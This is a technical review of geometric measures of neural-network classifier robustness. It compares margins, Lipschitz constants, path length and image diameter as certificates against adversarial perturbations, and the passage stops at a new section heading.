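# Geometric Measures of Classifier Robustness Beyond Margins and Lipschitz Constants

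## What margins and Lipschitz constants measure, and where they fall short

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. It is robust if small changes to an input leave its decision unchanged. Neural networks often are not robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of work on the problem, reports that two groups found independently in 2013 and 2014 that a deliberately chosen change can flip a network's prediction, even when the change is too small for a person to see. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

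Researchers usually measure a classifier's robustness by its margin or its Lipschitz constant. The margin is how far an input or its score lies from a change of decision, and the Lipschitz constant is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. More recent proposals measure other geometric properties, such as the length of the path that the output travels, the size of the set of outputs that a perturbation can produce, and the thickness or curvature of the boundary between classes. The usefulness of these newer measures depends on what the margin and Lipschitz constant leave out.

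### Perturbations and attacks

A neural network classifier with K classes is a function F that maps an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel values, to K raw scores F₁(x), …, F_K(x), called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, but the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the largest logit.

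A change to an input counts as small if the result stays within the input's perturbation set, usually a ball of radius ε in a stated norm. The l∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so every pixel may change by up to ε at once. The l2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

An attack searches the perturbation set for an input that the network gets wrong. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put at the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It starts at some point in the ball, often a random one, and computes the gradient of the loss (the training penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) with respect to the input. Then it takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the point back into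 the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. For an l∞ ball the update is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back onto the ball. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.) Nothing guarantees that this finds the worst point, since the loss has many local peaks. But when Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks which rely on gradients alone would not do much better.

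Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within each example's perturbation set, rather than the average loss on the original data. It uses PGD during training to approximate the worst case. The resulting networks were 89% accurate under PGD on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best figure of this kind for CIFAR-10 in 2026, achieved by a network trained on 300 million generated images.

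Figures like these are robust accuracies, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. They can only overestimate robustness, because an attack may fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Abuduweili and Liu (2024) note in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* that attacks give an upper bound on robustness and verification gives a lower one. The lower bound is a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the decision at a given input. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at radius ε.

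### From a margin to a certificate

The output margin M(x) is the top logit minus the runner-up at the input x. The adversarial distance is the size of the smallest input change that alters the decision. Both are called "margin" in the literature, which causes some confusion because the first is measured in the output space and the second in the input space. Computing the output margin takes one evaluation of the network. The adversarial distance is the quantity of interest, but for networks with the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), deciding whether it exceeds a given ε is NP-complete, and no known method does so in time polynomial in the size of the network.

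The Lipschitz constant connects the two. It is the smallest L such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. This is the global constant. The local constant at an input compares only pairs within some small ball around it, so it can be smaller but never larger. Both have an equivalent in terms of derivatives, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) set out in the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and its spectral norm, or largest singular value, is the most by which it can stretch a vector in the l2 norm. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere in the region.

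Now suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. The vector of logits moves by some v, whose length is at most L‖δ‖₂. For the decision to change, some rival class must make up the whole margin M(x). The most efficient way to spend a movement of fixed length is to lower the top logit by an amount a and raise the rival by the same a, leaving all others alone. That movement has length √2·a and closes a gap of 2a, which is √2 times its length. So the margin shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂, and the decision cannot change as long as

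‖δ‖₂ < M(x) / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. For l∞ perturbations, with L also measured in the l∞ norm, each of the two logits can move by the full L‖δ‖∞, so 2 replaces √2.

If a classifier outputs logits of 5, 2 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 2, its margin is 3 and its certified radius is 3/(1.414 × 2), or about 1.06. A perturbation of that length can move the logits by at most 2.12, which is just enough to lower the 5 and raise the 2 until they tie at 3.5. After a perturbation of length 0.5 in any direction, the margin is still at least about 1.59.

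Once L is known, computing the certificate only requires running the network. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same near x, even if that prediction is wrong.

### Why neither number is enough alone

Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten raises the logits to 50, 20 and 10, the margin to 30 and the Lipschitz constant to 20. The decision boundary doesn't move, so every input keeps its class and its adversarial distance. The certified radius is still 1.06. A margin therefore can't be interpreted without the Lipschitz constant. The network's apparent confidence does change, with the softmax probability of the top class rising from about 0.94 to within a trillionth of 1.

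Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing any Lipschitz network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same decision boundary, accuracy and resistance to attack. A small Lipschitz constant alone is therefore no evidence of robustness. Training can also change the scale of the logits. Béthune and colleagues prove that as an unconstrained network drives the usual cross-entropy loss towards zero on its training data, its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. Two copies of a network may therefore differ in both margin and Lipschitz constant only because one trained for longer.

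A network can have a much larger raw margin than another at the same image and still be less robust there. Around one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues plotted the margins of an ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, and a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The ResNet's margin was 10.2 at the image but fell to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07. By the inequality above, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. The other network had a margin of only 0.34 at the image, but its certified radius was about 0.24.

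The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant is unchanged by rescaling, but it can change when the same function is added to every logit, which affects no decision. Suppose the network in the example above has three classes and we add 1000 times the first input coordinate to each logit. The differences between logits stay the same, but the Lipschitz constant rises from 2 to more than 1700 and the certified radius falls from 1.06 to about 0.001. We can avoid this by bounding the slope of each difference F_y − F_j between the top class y and a rival j, instead of the slope of the whole logit vector. Tsuzuku and colleagues give a version of the certificate that does this for the last layer. Even then, the constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the region, even if that slope leads away from the boundary or is far from it.

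### Loose constants

All this requires knowing L, which nobody does for an ordinary network. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) showed in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that for three-layer ReLU networks, even approximating it within any fixed factor is NP-hard. This is because one can build a network whose Lipschitz constant is non-zero exactly when another network has a positive output somewhere, and any multiplicative approximation of that constant would reveal whether it is zero.

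In practice, people bound a network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the constants of its layers. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. The constant of each weight matrix is its spectral norm, which is easy to compute, and the constant of ReLU is 1, so the product of the spectral norms is a valid upper bound. This bound is usually far too high. It would be exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most came out aligned with the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the activations in between left it unchanged. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces part of the looseness to the activations, because the product holds for any activation with constant 1 and so does not use the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1.

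*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) instead estimates the constant from below, using the largest gradient found at a sample of inputs. This helps show how loose the product bound is, but it cannot certify robustness, because underestimating L makes the radius too large.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the looseness arises. They computed the margin divided by the layer-by-layer bound, by the global constant and by the local constant, and then the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation that an attack could find. In that order, each of the four quantities should be no larger than the next. The table gives the factor by which each falls short of the next, for a small convolutional network with ordinary training and for the same network after Lipschitz-margin training, a method that makes the correct class's score exceed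 the others by the margin that a chosen radius requires.

| Step | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer bound to global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global to local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant to smallest perturbation found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

These figures are estimates, because the two true constants came from sampled gradients and the last quantity came from an attack. For the ordinary network, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation that fooled it was 0.97, about eighty times as large. Nearly all of this gap comes from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. A factor of 1.82 would remain even if the local constant were computed perfectly. Lipschitz-margin training raised the median certified radius to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation that fooled the ordinary network.

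### The critique by Huster and colleagues, and the replies

In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) attributed the limitations to how people compute the Lipschitz constant, not to the constant itself. They first proved that good Lipschitz classifiers exist. If examples of different classes always lie more than c apart, some function with slope at most 2/c classifies every example correctly and gives the same label to every point within c/2 of it. In CIFAR-10, 95% of the images are at least 4.58 away in l2 distance from the nearest image of another class, so certificates of 2.29 are possible for them in principle. Huster and colleagues conceded that the function in their proof, which classifies by distance to stored examples, would probably do badly on new images.

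The negative result concerns the absolute value, |x|. Its slope is never steeper than 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. The layer-by-layer bound for this network is 2, because it allows for both units being active at once, which never happens.

No ReLU network can compute |x| with a layer-by-layer bound below 2 in the l∞ norm, even though |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. To prove this, Huster and colleagues add up all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the size of the slope at each far end. For |x|, the slope jumps from −1 to 1, a change of 2, and has size 1 at both ends, so the total is 4. A ReLU network with a layer-by-layer bound of k can reach a total of at most 2k, so k must be at least 2. A sine wave also has a Lipschitz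 constant of 1, but its slope never stops changing, and no finite bound lets a network approximate it closely along the whole line. Penalizing the layer-by-layer bound during training therefore pushes a network to be less wiggly than a limit on its true Lipschitz constant would require.

Experiments by Huster and colleagues fit this account. When they penalised the bound in a two-layer network on MNIST, the certified region grew at first, but then accuracy fell and the region stopped growing. This happened on the training data as much as on the test data, which suggests underfitting. Bounding pairs of layers together gave better results, and it gives the right answer for |x|, but not for some other simple functions.

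Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) responded within months, in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, by changing the network's activation function. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, no layer can enlarge a gradient, so a function with slope 1 almost everywhere requires layers that never shrink one. A ReLU shrinks the gradient whenever it blocks a signal, and if it never blocks one, the network is linear. Anil and colleagues replaced it with GroupSort, which sorts its inputs within small groups. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves gradients. A GroupSort network can compute the absolute value by turning x into (x, −x), sorting the pair so that the larger comes first, and reading off the first entry. The layer-by-layer l∞ bound is now exactly 1.

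They then proved that GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their weights can approximate every scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded set. The proof uses l∞ limits on most of the weight matrices, and it left open whether the result holds under the l2 limits that practitioners prefer. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) have since shown, in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, that residual networks with ReLU, where each layer adds a correction to its input, can also approximate these functions. Brau and colleagues list the general case of several outputs as still unknown.

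Béthune and colleagues quote the critique and reply with the rescaling argument that a Lipschitz constraint limits the slope of the score but not the shape of the boundary. They trained a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class collection of photographs, after giving the images random labels. They blame the poor accuracy of earlier constrained networks largely on loss functions with badly chosen settings. Their reply only partly answers Huster and colleagues, because nobody can compute the true constant needed to rescale a network exactly, and dividing by the layer-by-layer bound instead leaves margins too small to certify much. The architecture of Anil and colleagues closes the gap between the bound and the constant.

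For two classes and a single score, the ideal case is the signed distance function, whose value at x is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its certificate equals the adversarial distance exactly. Béthune and colleagues show that no classifier with the same errors has better certificates. But writing the function down requires already knowing the boundary of the best possible classifier.

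Networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, called 1-Lipschitz networks, have since become much larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a family with up to two billion parameters, whose weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them. With extra training images from an image generator, the best version for CIFAR-10 classifies 92.7% of test images correctly and certifies 81.7% at an l2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), but only 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, the figures are 57.0% correct and 41.2% certified at 36/255. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, classifies 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4% at that radius. Both versions obey the same Lipschitz constraint, so the drop in accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0% must come from training for wider margins.

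Brau and colleagues describe two further difficulties in their review. Standard attention layers, which are central to transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and no transformer has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Certifying programs can also be wrong. One common way to compute a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Flaws in the reference code of one well-known method let a network pass as certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius within which attacks succeeded.

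### Four questions for any other measure

The certificate is useful for 1-Lipschitz networks, which are designed around it. Most networks are not, and for them a gap remains between the certificate we can compute and the adversarial distance we want to know. The alternative measures are attempts to describe that gap. The obvious question about each is whether it gives an upper or lower bound on the adversarial distance, or neither. A measure that gives neither may still correlate with robustness across trained networks, but that is a weaker, purely empirical claim.

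It also matters whether rescaling the logits changes the measure. If it does, a comparison between two networks may reflect only the scale of their outputs, unless that scale is fixed first. The measure should also take account of the decision boundary. An output can move a long way without changing the class, as the example with the thousandfold shift shows, so a measure of movement alone can overstate fragility. Finally, the measure should be computable for a network of useful size. The adversarial distance fully meets the other three criteria, but it can't be computed for networks of that size.

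## How displacement, image size, path length and the Lipschitz constant bound one another

When an input moves in a straight line from x to x + δ, the output traces a curve, and there are several ways to say how far it has moved. The output displacement is the distance between the two ends of the curve. The diameter of the curve is the largest distance between any two of its points. The path length is the total distance that the output travels, including any movement back over the same ground. The Lipschitz constant L gives a fourth figure, L‖δ‖, which is how far the output would travel if it moved at its fastest possible rate all the way. The four always come in the same order:

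displacement ≤ diameter ≤ path length ≤ L‖δ‖.

### Why the order holds

To define path length exactly, choose points x₀ = x, x₁, …, xₙ = x + δ in order along the segment, and add up the distances between the outputs at neighbouring points. Extra points can only raise this sum. The path length is the smallest number that no such sum exceeds. Each inequality then takes one line:

- Displacement ≤ diameter, because the two ends of the curve are among the points that the diameter compares.
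- Diameter ≤ path length, because the distance between any two points on the curve is a single term in one of these sums.
- Path length ≤ L‖δ‖, because each term ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ₋₁)‖ is at most L‖xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁‖, and the input distances along the segment add up to ‖δ‖.

Displacement depends only on the endpoints, so it does not reflect an excursion in which the output goes far away and comes back. The diameter includes that excursion, but repeating the excursion does not increase the diameter. Path length includes all movement. L‖δ‖ applies the rate of movement at the steepest point to the whole path.

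Path length already appears, unnamed, in the proofs of two well-known certificates. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, start from the fact that a rival class j can overtake the top class y only if the difference F_y − F_j falls by its whole starting value. The fall is the sum of the slopes along the segment, so the perturbation must satisfy

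‖δ‖ ≥ (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / (average gradient norm of F_y − F_j along the segment).

They then replace the average with the largest gradient norm anywhere in a ball around x, which is a local Lipschitz constant. The version with the average is nearly a path-length certificate, but slightly weaker, because the gradient norm is the steepest slope at each point, even where the segment runs in another direction.

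Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, need a different proof for ReLU networks because the gradient does not exist at their kinks. They cut the segment at the kinks, add up the absolute change in the score over each piece, and show that this sum lies between the net change and L‖δ‖. Since the score is linear on each piece, the sum equals the score's path length along the segment.

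### Three scores on one segment

Suppose an input moves along a segment of length 1, and a score, such as the top logit minus a rival logit, starts at 1. The decision changes when the score drops below 0.

Of the three scores, only A changes the decision. It falls at slope 2 along the whole segment, reaching 0 halfway and ending at −1. Score B zigzags between 1 and 0.8 at slope 2 and ends at 1. Score C is flat except for one drop of 0.5 at slope 20, which takes up 0.025 of the segment.

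The decision changes only if the score moves by more than 1. The diameter and the path length therefore each certify the part of the segment over which they are at most 1, and the Lipschitz constant L certifies a distance of 1/L.

| | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Image diameter | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Path length | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Lipschitz constant | 2 | 2 | 20 |
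| Distance certified by diameter | 0.5 | whole segment | whole segment |
| Distance certified by path length | 0.5 | 0.5 | whole segment |
| Distance certified by Lipschitz constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

For A, all three certificates are exact. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so each bound in the chain holds with equality. Hein and Andriushchenko also note that their bound is exact for linear classifiers.

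B's movements cancel out, but neither path length nor the Lipschitz constant reflects this. Halfway along, the score has travelled a total distance of 1, and both numbers are consistent with it having gone straight down.

C's Lipschitz constant depends entirely on 2.5% of the segment. As the drop gets steeper, L grows without limit, but the path length stays at 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier looks much like C, nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between classes. For such a classifier, a global constant measures only the transitions. Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate tries balls of every radius around x and keeps the best result, which helps if the drop is far from x. For C, it certifies 0.4 if the drop begins at 0.4, because the slope is zero until then, but still only 0.05 if the drop begins at x.

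The table has no certificate from displacement, because displacement depends only on the scores at the two ends of the segment. A score that starts at 1, falls to −1 and returns to 1 has a displacement of 0.

### From one path to a ball

An attacker can change the input in any direction, and a bound on the output path along one segment doesn't limit how much the output changes along others. For example, the score 1 − 100x₂ stays constant when only the first coordinate changes, but increasing the second coordinate from 0 to just over 0.01 makes the score negative. A certificate for a ball of radius ε around x therefore needs either the longest output path over all straight segments from x within the ball, or the image of the whole ball.

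Going from a path to a ball also changes the order of the chain. The output still travels at most Lε along any segment from x. But the diameter of the image is the largest distance between outputs from any two points in the ball, and since those points can be 2ε apart, it can be as large as 2Lε. If score A continues at the same slope on the other side of x, it ranges from 1 − 2r to 1 + 2r over a ball of radius r. The diameter is then 4r, so it certifies a radius of only 0.25, half of what the Lipschitz constant certifies.

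We can avoid this loss by measuring from the centre. The largest displacement from F(x) to any point of the image is never more than the longest path from x, and so never more than Lε. Even this counts movement that takes the output away from the decision boundary. The decision depends only on how far the image extends towards the boundary, which is the largest value of F_j − F_y over the ball. (The volume of the image has no place in the chain at all, since a long, thin image can have almost no volume and still cross the boundary.)

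*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) lets eight pixels in a small image of a handwritten zero take any value from black to white, and computes the range of the network's logit for "zero". The logit was 11.8 for the original image and could vary from 7.0 to 13.4. The width of this range, which the paper calls the reachability diameter, is 6.4, but 1.6 of that is upward movement, which on its own could only help the correct class. The network's confidence in "zero" never fell below 74.36%, so no other class could exceed 25.64% and the decision was safe.

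Computing the exact image of a ball is usually infeasible. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes the usual substitute, an outer approximation that contains the image. Bounding how far the image extends in each of a chosen set of output-space directions encloses it in a polyhedron. The choice of directions matters because an enclosure can fit closely overall and still be loose near the boundary. In one experiment in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020), the tightest enclosure of a given type extended beyond the safe region even though every output was safe. A method that targeted certification directly succeeded on the same network.

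### What a tighter bound costs

The Lipschitz constant L is defined as the largest ratio of displacement to input distance, so the two ends of the chain would be equal if we took the worst case over all starting points and segment lengths. For score C, a segment of length 0.025 that starts at the top of the drop has a displacement of 0.5, which equals 20 × 0.025. The other measures can improve on L only for a particular input and radius, so we have to recalculate them for every input, while a single global L covers all inputs.

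Every quantity in the chain is practical to compute for a ReLU network along a line segment. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that splits the segment into pieces on which the network is exactly linear. The path length is the sum of the distances between the outputs at consecutive breakpoints, the diameter is the largest distance between any two of these outputs, and the steepest piece gives the Lipschitz constant along the segment.

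With l ReLU layers of d units each, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to dˡ, which is polynomial in d if the number of layers is fixed. The algorithm often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Three convolutional networks had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces between a black image and a CIFAR-10 test image. Sampling a few points would take less computation, but it can only underestimate the path length, and it can miss changes of decision. The exact method found a stretch of "strong left" inside a region of "weak left" in an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which evenly spaced samples had missed.

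Sotoudeh and Thakur get speed and precision by restricting the analysis to a line. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and no finite set of lines through x covers a ball around it.

Ruan and colleagues' method shows how the number of evaluations needed grows with dimension. It uses a Lipschitz constant K to bound the score between evaluations. If two evaluations a distance h apart give values a and b, the score between them cannot fall below (a + b)/2 − Kh/2. Score B is 1, 0.8 and 1 at the points 0, 0.5 and 1, so with K = 2 it cannot fall below 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 anywhere on the segment. Three evaluations therefore certify the whole segment, whereas one certified only half. Score C, with K = 20, needs about twenty evenly spaced evaluations.

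A grid of twenty values per pixel has more than 25 billion points when eight pixels vary. Ruan and colleagues avoid visiting every point by searching adaptively, one dimension nested inside another, but they prove that the general problem is NP-complete in the number of input dimensions that change. They also describe a faster version that estimates K as the steepest slope seen so far times a safety factor. This weakens the guarantee for any finite run, because a narrow dip between two evaluations would not affect the estimate.

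Computing a local Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-complete, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025). Weng and colleagues estimate it by sampling gradients in a ball around the input and using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict the largest. They divide the margin by this estimate to get a robustness score called CLEVER. The method works on large ImageNet networks, where 50 to 100 batches of 1,024 gradients are usually enough and each batch takes 3 to 9 seconds on a single graphics card of the time.

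But the result is not a certificate. On one of these networks, Inception-v3, with randomly chosen target classes, 23% of the images had an l2 score larger than a perturbation that an attack had already found, which is impossible for a true lower bound. Weng and colleagues report that the excess was fairly small.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) says that Lipschitz certificates are loose because L is hard to bound tightly and because even the exact L describes only the worst case. Path length and image size can help with the second problem. In the small, ordinarily trained network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, nearly all the looseness came from the bound on L, so improving that bound would have helped far more than switching to path length or image size. Networks that behave more like score C have more to gain from these two measures.

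### Comparison with the output margin

All four quantities scale with the logits, as the output margin does, so they indicate robustness only when compared with the margin. The decision cannot change if the margin is 3 and the image diameter is 2, but it might if the margin is 0.1 and the diameter is only 0.2.

Ruan and colleagues define one network as strictly more robust than another if its reachability diameter is smaller, regardless of margin. Suppose two networks each choose between two classes. Over the perturbation set, the first network's confidence in the correct class ranges from 45% to 55%, and the second's ranges from 60% to 100%. The first has a diameter of 10 percentage points and the second has a diameter of 40. The first is therefore more robust by this definition, even though only its decision can change. Their separate safety test, which checks whether any rival class can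 overtake the top class, would rank the two correctly.

An l2 distance between whole logit vectors should be compared with M(x)/√2, as in the basic certificate. Measuring each difference F_y − F_j separately removes the factor of √2 and any movement that all the logits share, but it takes K − 1 calculations for a network with K classes.

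## Path length in output space

When an input moves along a curve x(t), with t running from 0 to 1, its velocity x′(t) gives the speed and direction of travel at each moment. Multiplying this velocity by the Jacobian J gives the velocity of the output. The path length is the integral of the output's speed:

length = ∫₀¹ ‖J(x(t)) x′(t)‖ dt.

On the straight segment from x to x + δ, the input velocity is δ throughout, and dividing the length by ‖δ‖ gives the average stretch along the segment. The Lipschitz constant is instead the largest stretch at any point and in any direction. (A ReLU network has no Jacobian at its kinks, but a typical path crosses only finitely many, so they don't change the integral.)

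### Computing the length

Adding up the distances between outputs at sampled points can underestimate the path length but never overestimate it. The exact method, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call ExactLine, first finds every point on the input segment where the network switches from one linear piece to another. If the value entering a ReLU unit in the first layer goes from q at the start of the segment to r at the end, it crosses zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along, provided that fraction lies between 0 and 1. Between crossings, the layer's output moves in a straight line, so the same formula can be applied to each piece in every later layer.

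Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a toy network that scores loan applicants by age and income. As an applicant goes from age 20 and $30,000 a year to age 30 and $50,000, the values entering the network's two ReLU units go from (−1, 4) to (2, −2). The first unit switches on a third of the way along, and the second switches off at two thirds. The output moves from (0, 4) to (0, 2) to (1, 0) to (2, 0). Its path length is 2 + 2.24 + 1 = 5.24, while the displacement is 4.47. Estimating the path length from just the two ends and the midpoint would give 4.84.

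Large networks have thousands of pieces on a segment, so it would help to know how many samples are enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur studied this for integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path to explain a prediction. On three CIFAR-10 networks, excluding images that needed more than 1,000 samples, about 90 to 220 samples on average were enough to come within 5% of the exact answer. Path length may need more samples, because errors in integrated gradients can cancel, while missing a zigzag between two samples always shortens the estimate.

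### Growth with depth in random networks

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) introduced path length, which they called trajectory length, in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* to study how complicated a function an architecture can compute, rather than to study robustness. They passed a curve, such as a circular arc between two images, through fully connected networks with random weights and measured the curve's length after each layer.

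The weights in a layer of k units had variance σ_w²/k. For wide ReLU networks, the theorem as printed states that expected length grows by a factor of at least about σ_w per layer. The proof is based on how the separation between two neighbouring points on the curve changes from one layer to the next. It uses only the part of the separation perpendicular to the position vector of one of them, because the random weights acting on this part are independent of those acting on that vector. The theorem therefore requires neighbouring points on the curve to differ in direction from the origin, not only in distance from it.

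Raghu and colleagues also proved a growth bound for hard tanh, an activation that leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips everything else to that range. The output of each hidden layer stays inside a cube with sides of length 2, so in a layer of 100 units no two outputs can be more than 20 apart, however deep the network is. If the path length keeps growing exponentially with depth, the added length must come from the curve folding back on itself.

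This folding explains the link between length and linear pieces. When the weights are large, nearly every hard-tanh unit sits at −1 or 1 and occasionally flips from one to the other. Each flip adds 2 to the distance travelled and moves the network onto a new linear piece, so the length is proportional to the number of pieces crossed. Raghu and colleagues proved this proportionality under the assumption that units are always saturated except during quick flips, and they observed a linear relationship in experiments even where the assumption failed. The proportionality doesn't hold for all functions, since a linear function has only one piece but its output path can be any length.

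They then measured length during training. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the image of a circular path joining two photographs got longer as training went on. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations to a standard mean and variance, made it shorter. This led them to try penalising the length directly. Their "trajectory regularization" layer adds a term to the loss proportional to the current length divided by the original length, and multiplies the layer's output by a learned factor. The length is quick to compute from the straight lines joining successive images in a training batch. Networks with this layer matched the accuracy of networks with batch normalization, and both were considerably more accurate than a network with neither.

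None of these experiments tested adversarial examples. Raghu and colleagues mention a "natural connection" to them, since an adversarial perturbation is a short input path with a large effect on the output, but leave it to future work. A longer output path between two photographs also may not indicate fragility. If the photographs belong to different classes, the output has to move from one class to the other, and it has to move further when the network separates them by a wide margin.

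### Standard initialization preserves expected length

Many readers took from this work that length grows exponentially with depth in deep networks generally. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, proved that for ReLU networks with the usual random starting weights it does not grow at all. If the input has n₀ dimensions, the output has n_L, and the hidden layers have widths n₁, n₂ and so on, the expected ratio of output length to input length is approximately

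C · √(n_L/n₀) · exp( −(5/8) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …) ),

where C is slightly below 1 and depends only on the output dimension. With five inputs, five outputs and 20 hidden layers of width 20, the ratio is about 0.51. Widening the hidden layers to 200 raises it to about 0.89. For a network with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, the size needed for CIFAR-10, the factor √(n_L/n₀) alone is about 0.06.

He initialization, the usual choice of starting weights, uses a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer, so σ_w = √2. In layers of equal width, these weights double the squared length of a small step on average. ReLU then sets about half the units to zero, which halves the squared length, so its expected value stays the same from layer to layer. The expected length still shrinks slightly, because the mean of a varying length is less than the square root of its mean square, and each layer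 adds variation.

The calculation also shows how far a worst-case bound can be from typical behaviour. A wide square matrix with these random weights has a spectral norm of about 2.83. Multiplying the norms of 20 such layers gives a Lipschitz bound of about a billion, while the expected path length is no greater than the length of the input path. Hanin and colleagues point out that random layers are independent, so the directions they stretch most do not tend to line up, as they would have to for the bound to be reached.

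The conflict with the earlier result has two causes. The first is a misprint in the last step of the proof by Raghu and colleagues, who confirmed to Hanin and colleagues that they had lost a factor of 2. The growth factor in the lower bound should be about σ_w/2 per layer, not σ_w. At He initialization, the printed bound implies that 20 layers lengthen a curve at least a thousandfold. The corrected bound implies only that the curve keeps at least about a thousandth of its original length, so it could grow, shrink or stay the same length.

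The second is the scale of the weights. Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the expected length by c for each layer, so length grows exponentially with depth if σ_w is above √2 and the layers are wide. At σ_w = 2, twenty layers produce a thousandfold increase. Raghu and colleagues ran many of their experiments at large weight scales. When they used the standard scale on CIFAR-10, they were surprised that the length did not grow exponentially before training. It began to do so as training increased the weights.

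This kind of growth indicates little about robustness, because it rescales the margins too. In a 20-layer ReLU network without biases, increasing every weight by 10% multiplies both the path length and every output margin by 6.7.

A small average could still hide a few random networks with enormous lengths. Hanin and colleagues rule this out by bounding the variance of the length ratio by n_L/n₀ and the mth moment by

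(n_L/n₀)^(m/2) · exp( c·m² · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …) )

for a constant c, provided m is small compared with the widths. With equal widths, the sum is depth divided by width, so extreme lengths are rare in any network that is wider than it is deep. They prove a similar result for surfaces and solids. The squared mean and the variance of the d-dimensional volume ratio are both at most (n_L/n₀)^d · exp(−(d(d − 1)/2) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)), so volumes shrink faster with depth than lengths do.

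Their experiments agree closely with the formula. In one, they computed the exact length of a unit segment's image for 500 random initializations of each architecture. Preliminary tests on convolutional and residual networks also showed a modest decline in length with depth. But all these results are for untrained networks, and the proof requires the layers to be independent, which they no longer are after training.

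### From path length to average gradients

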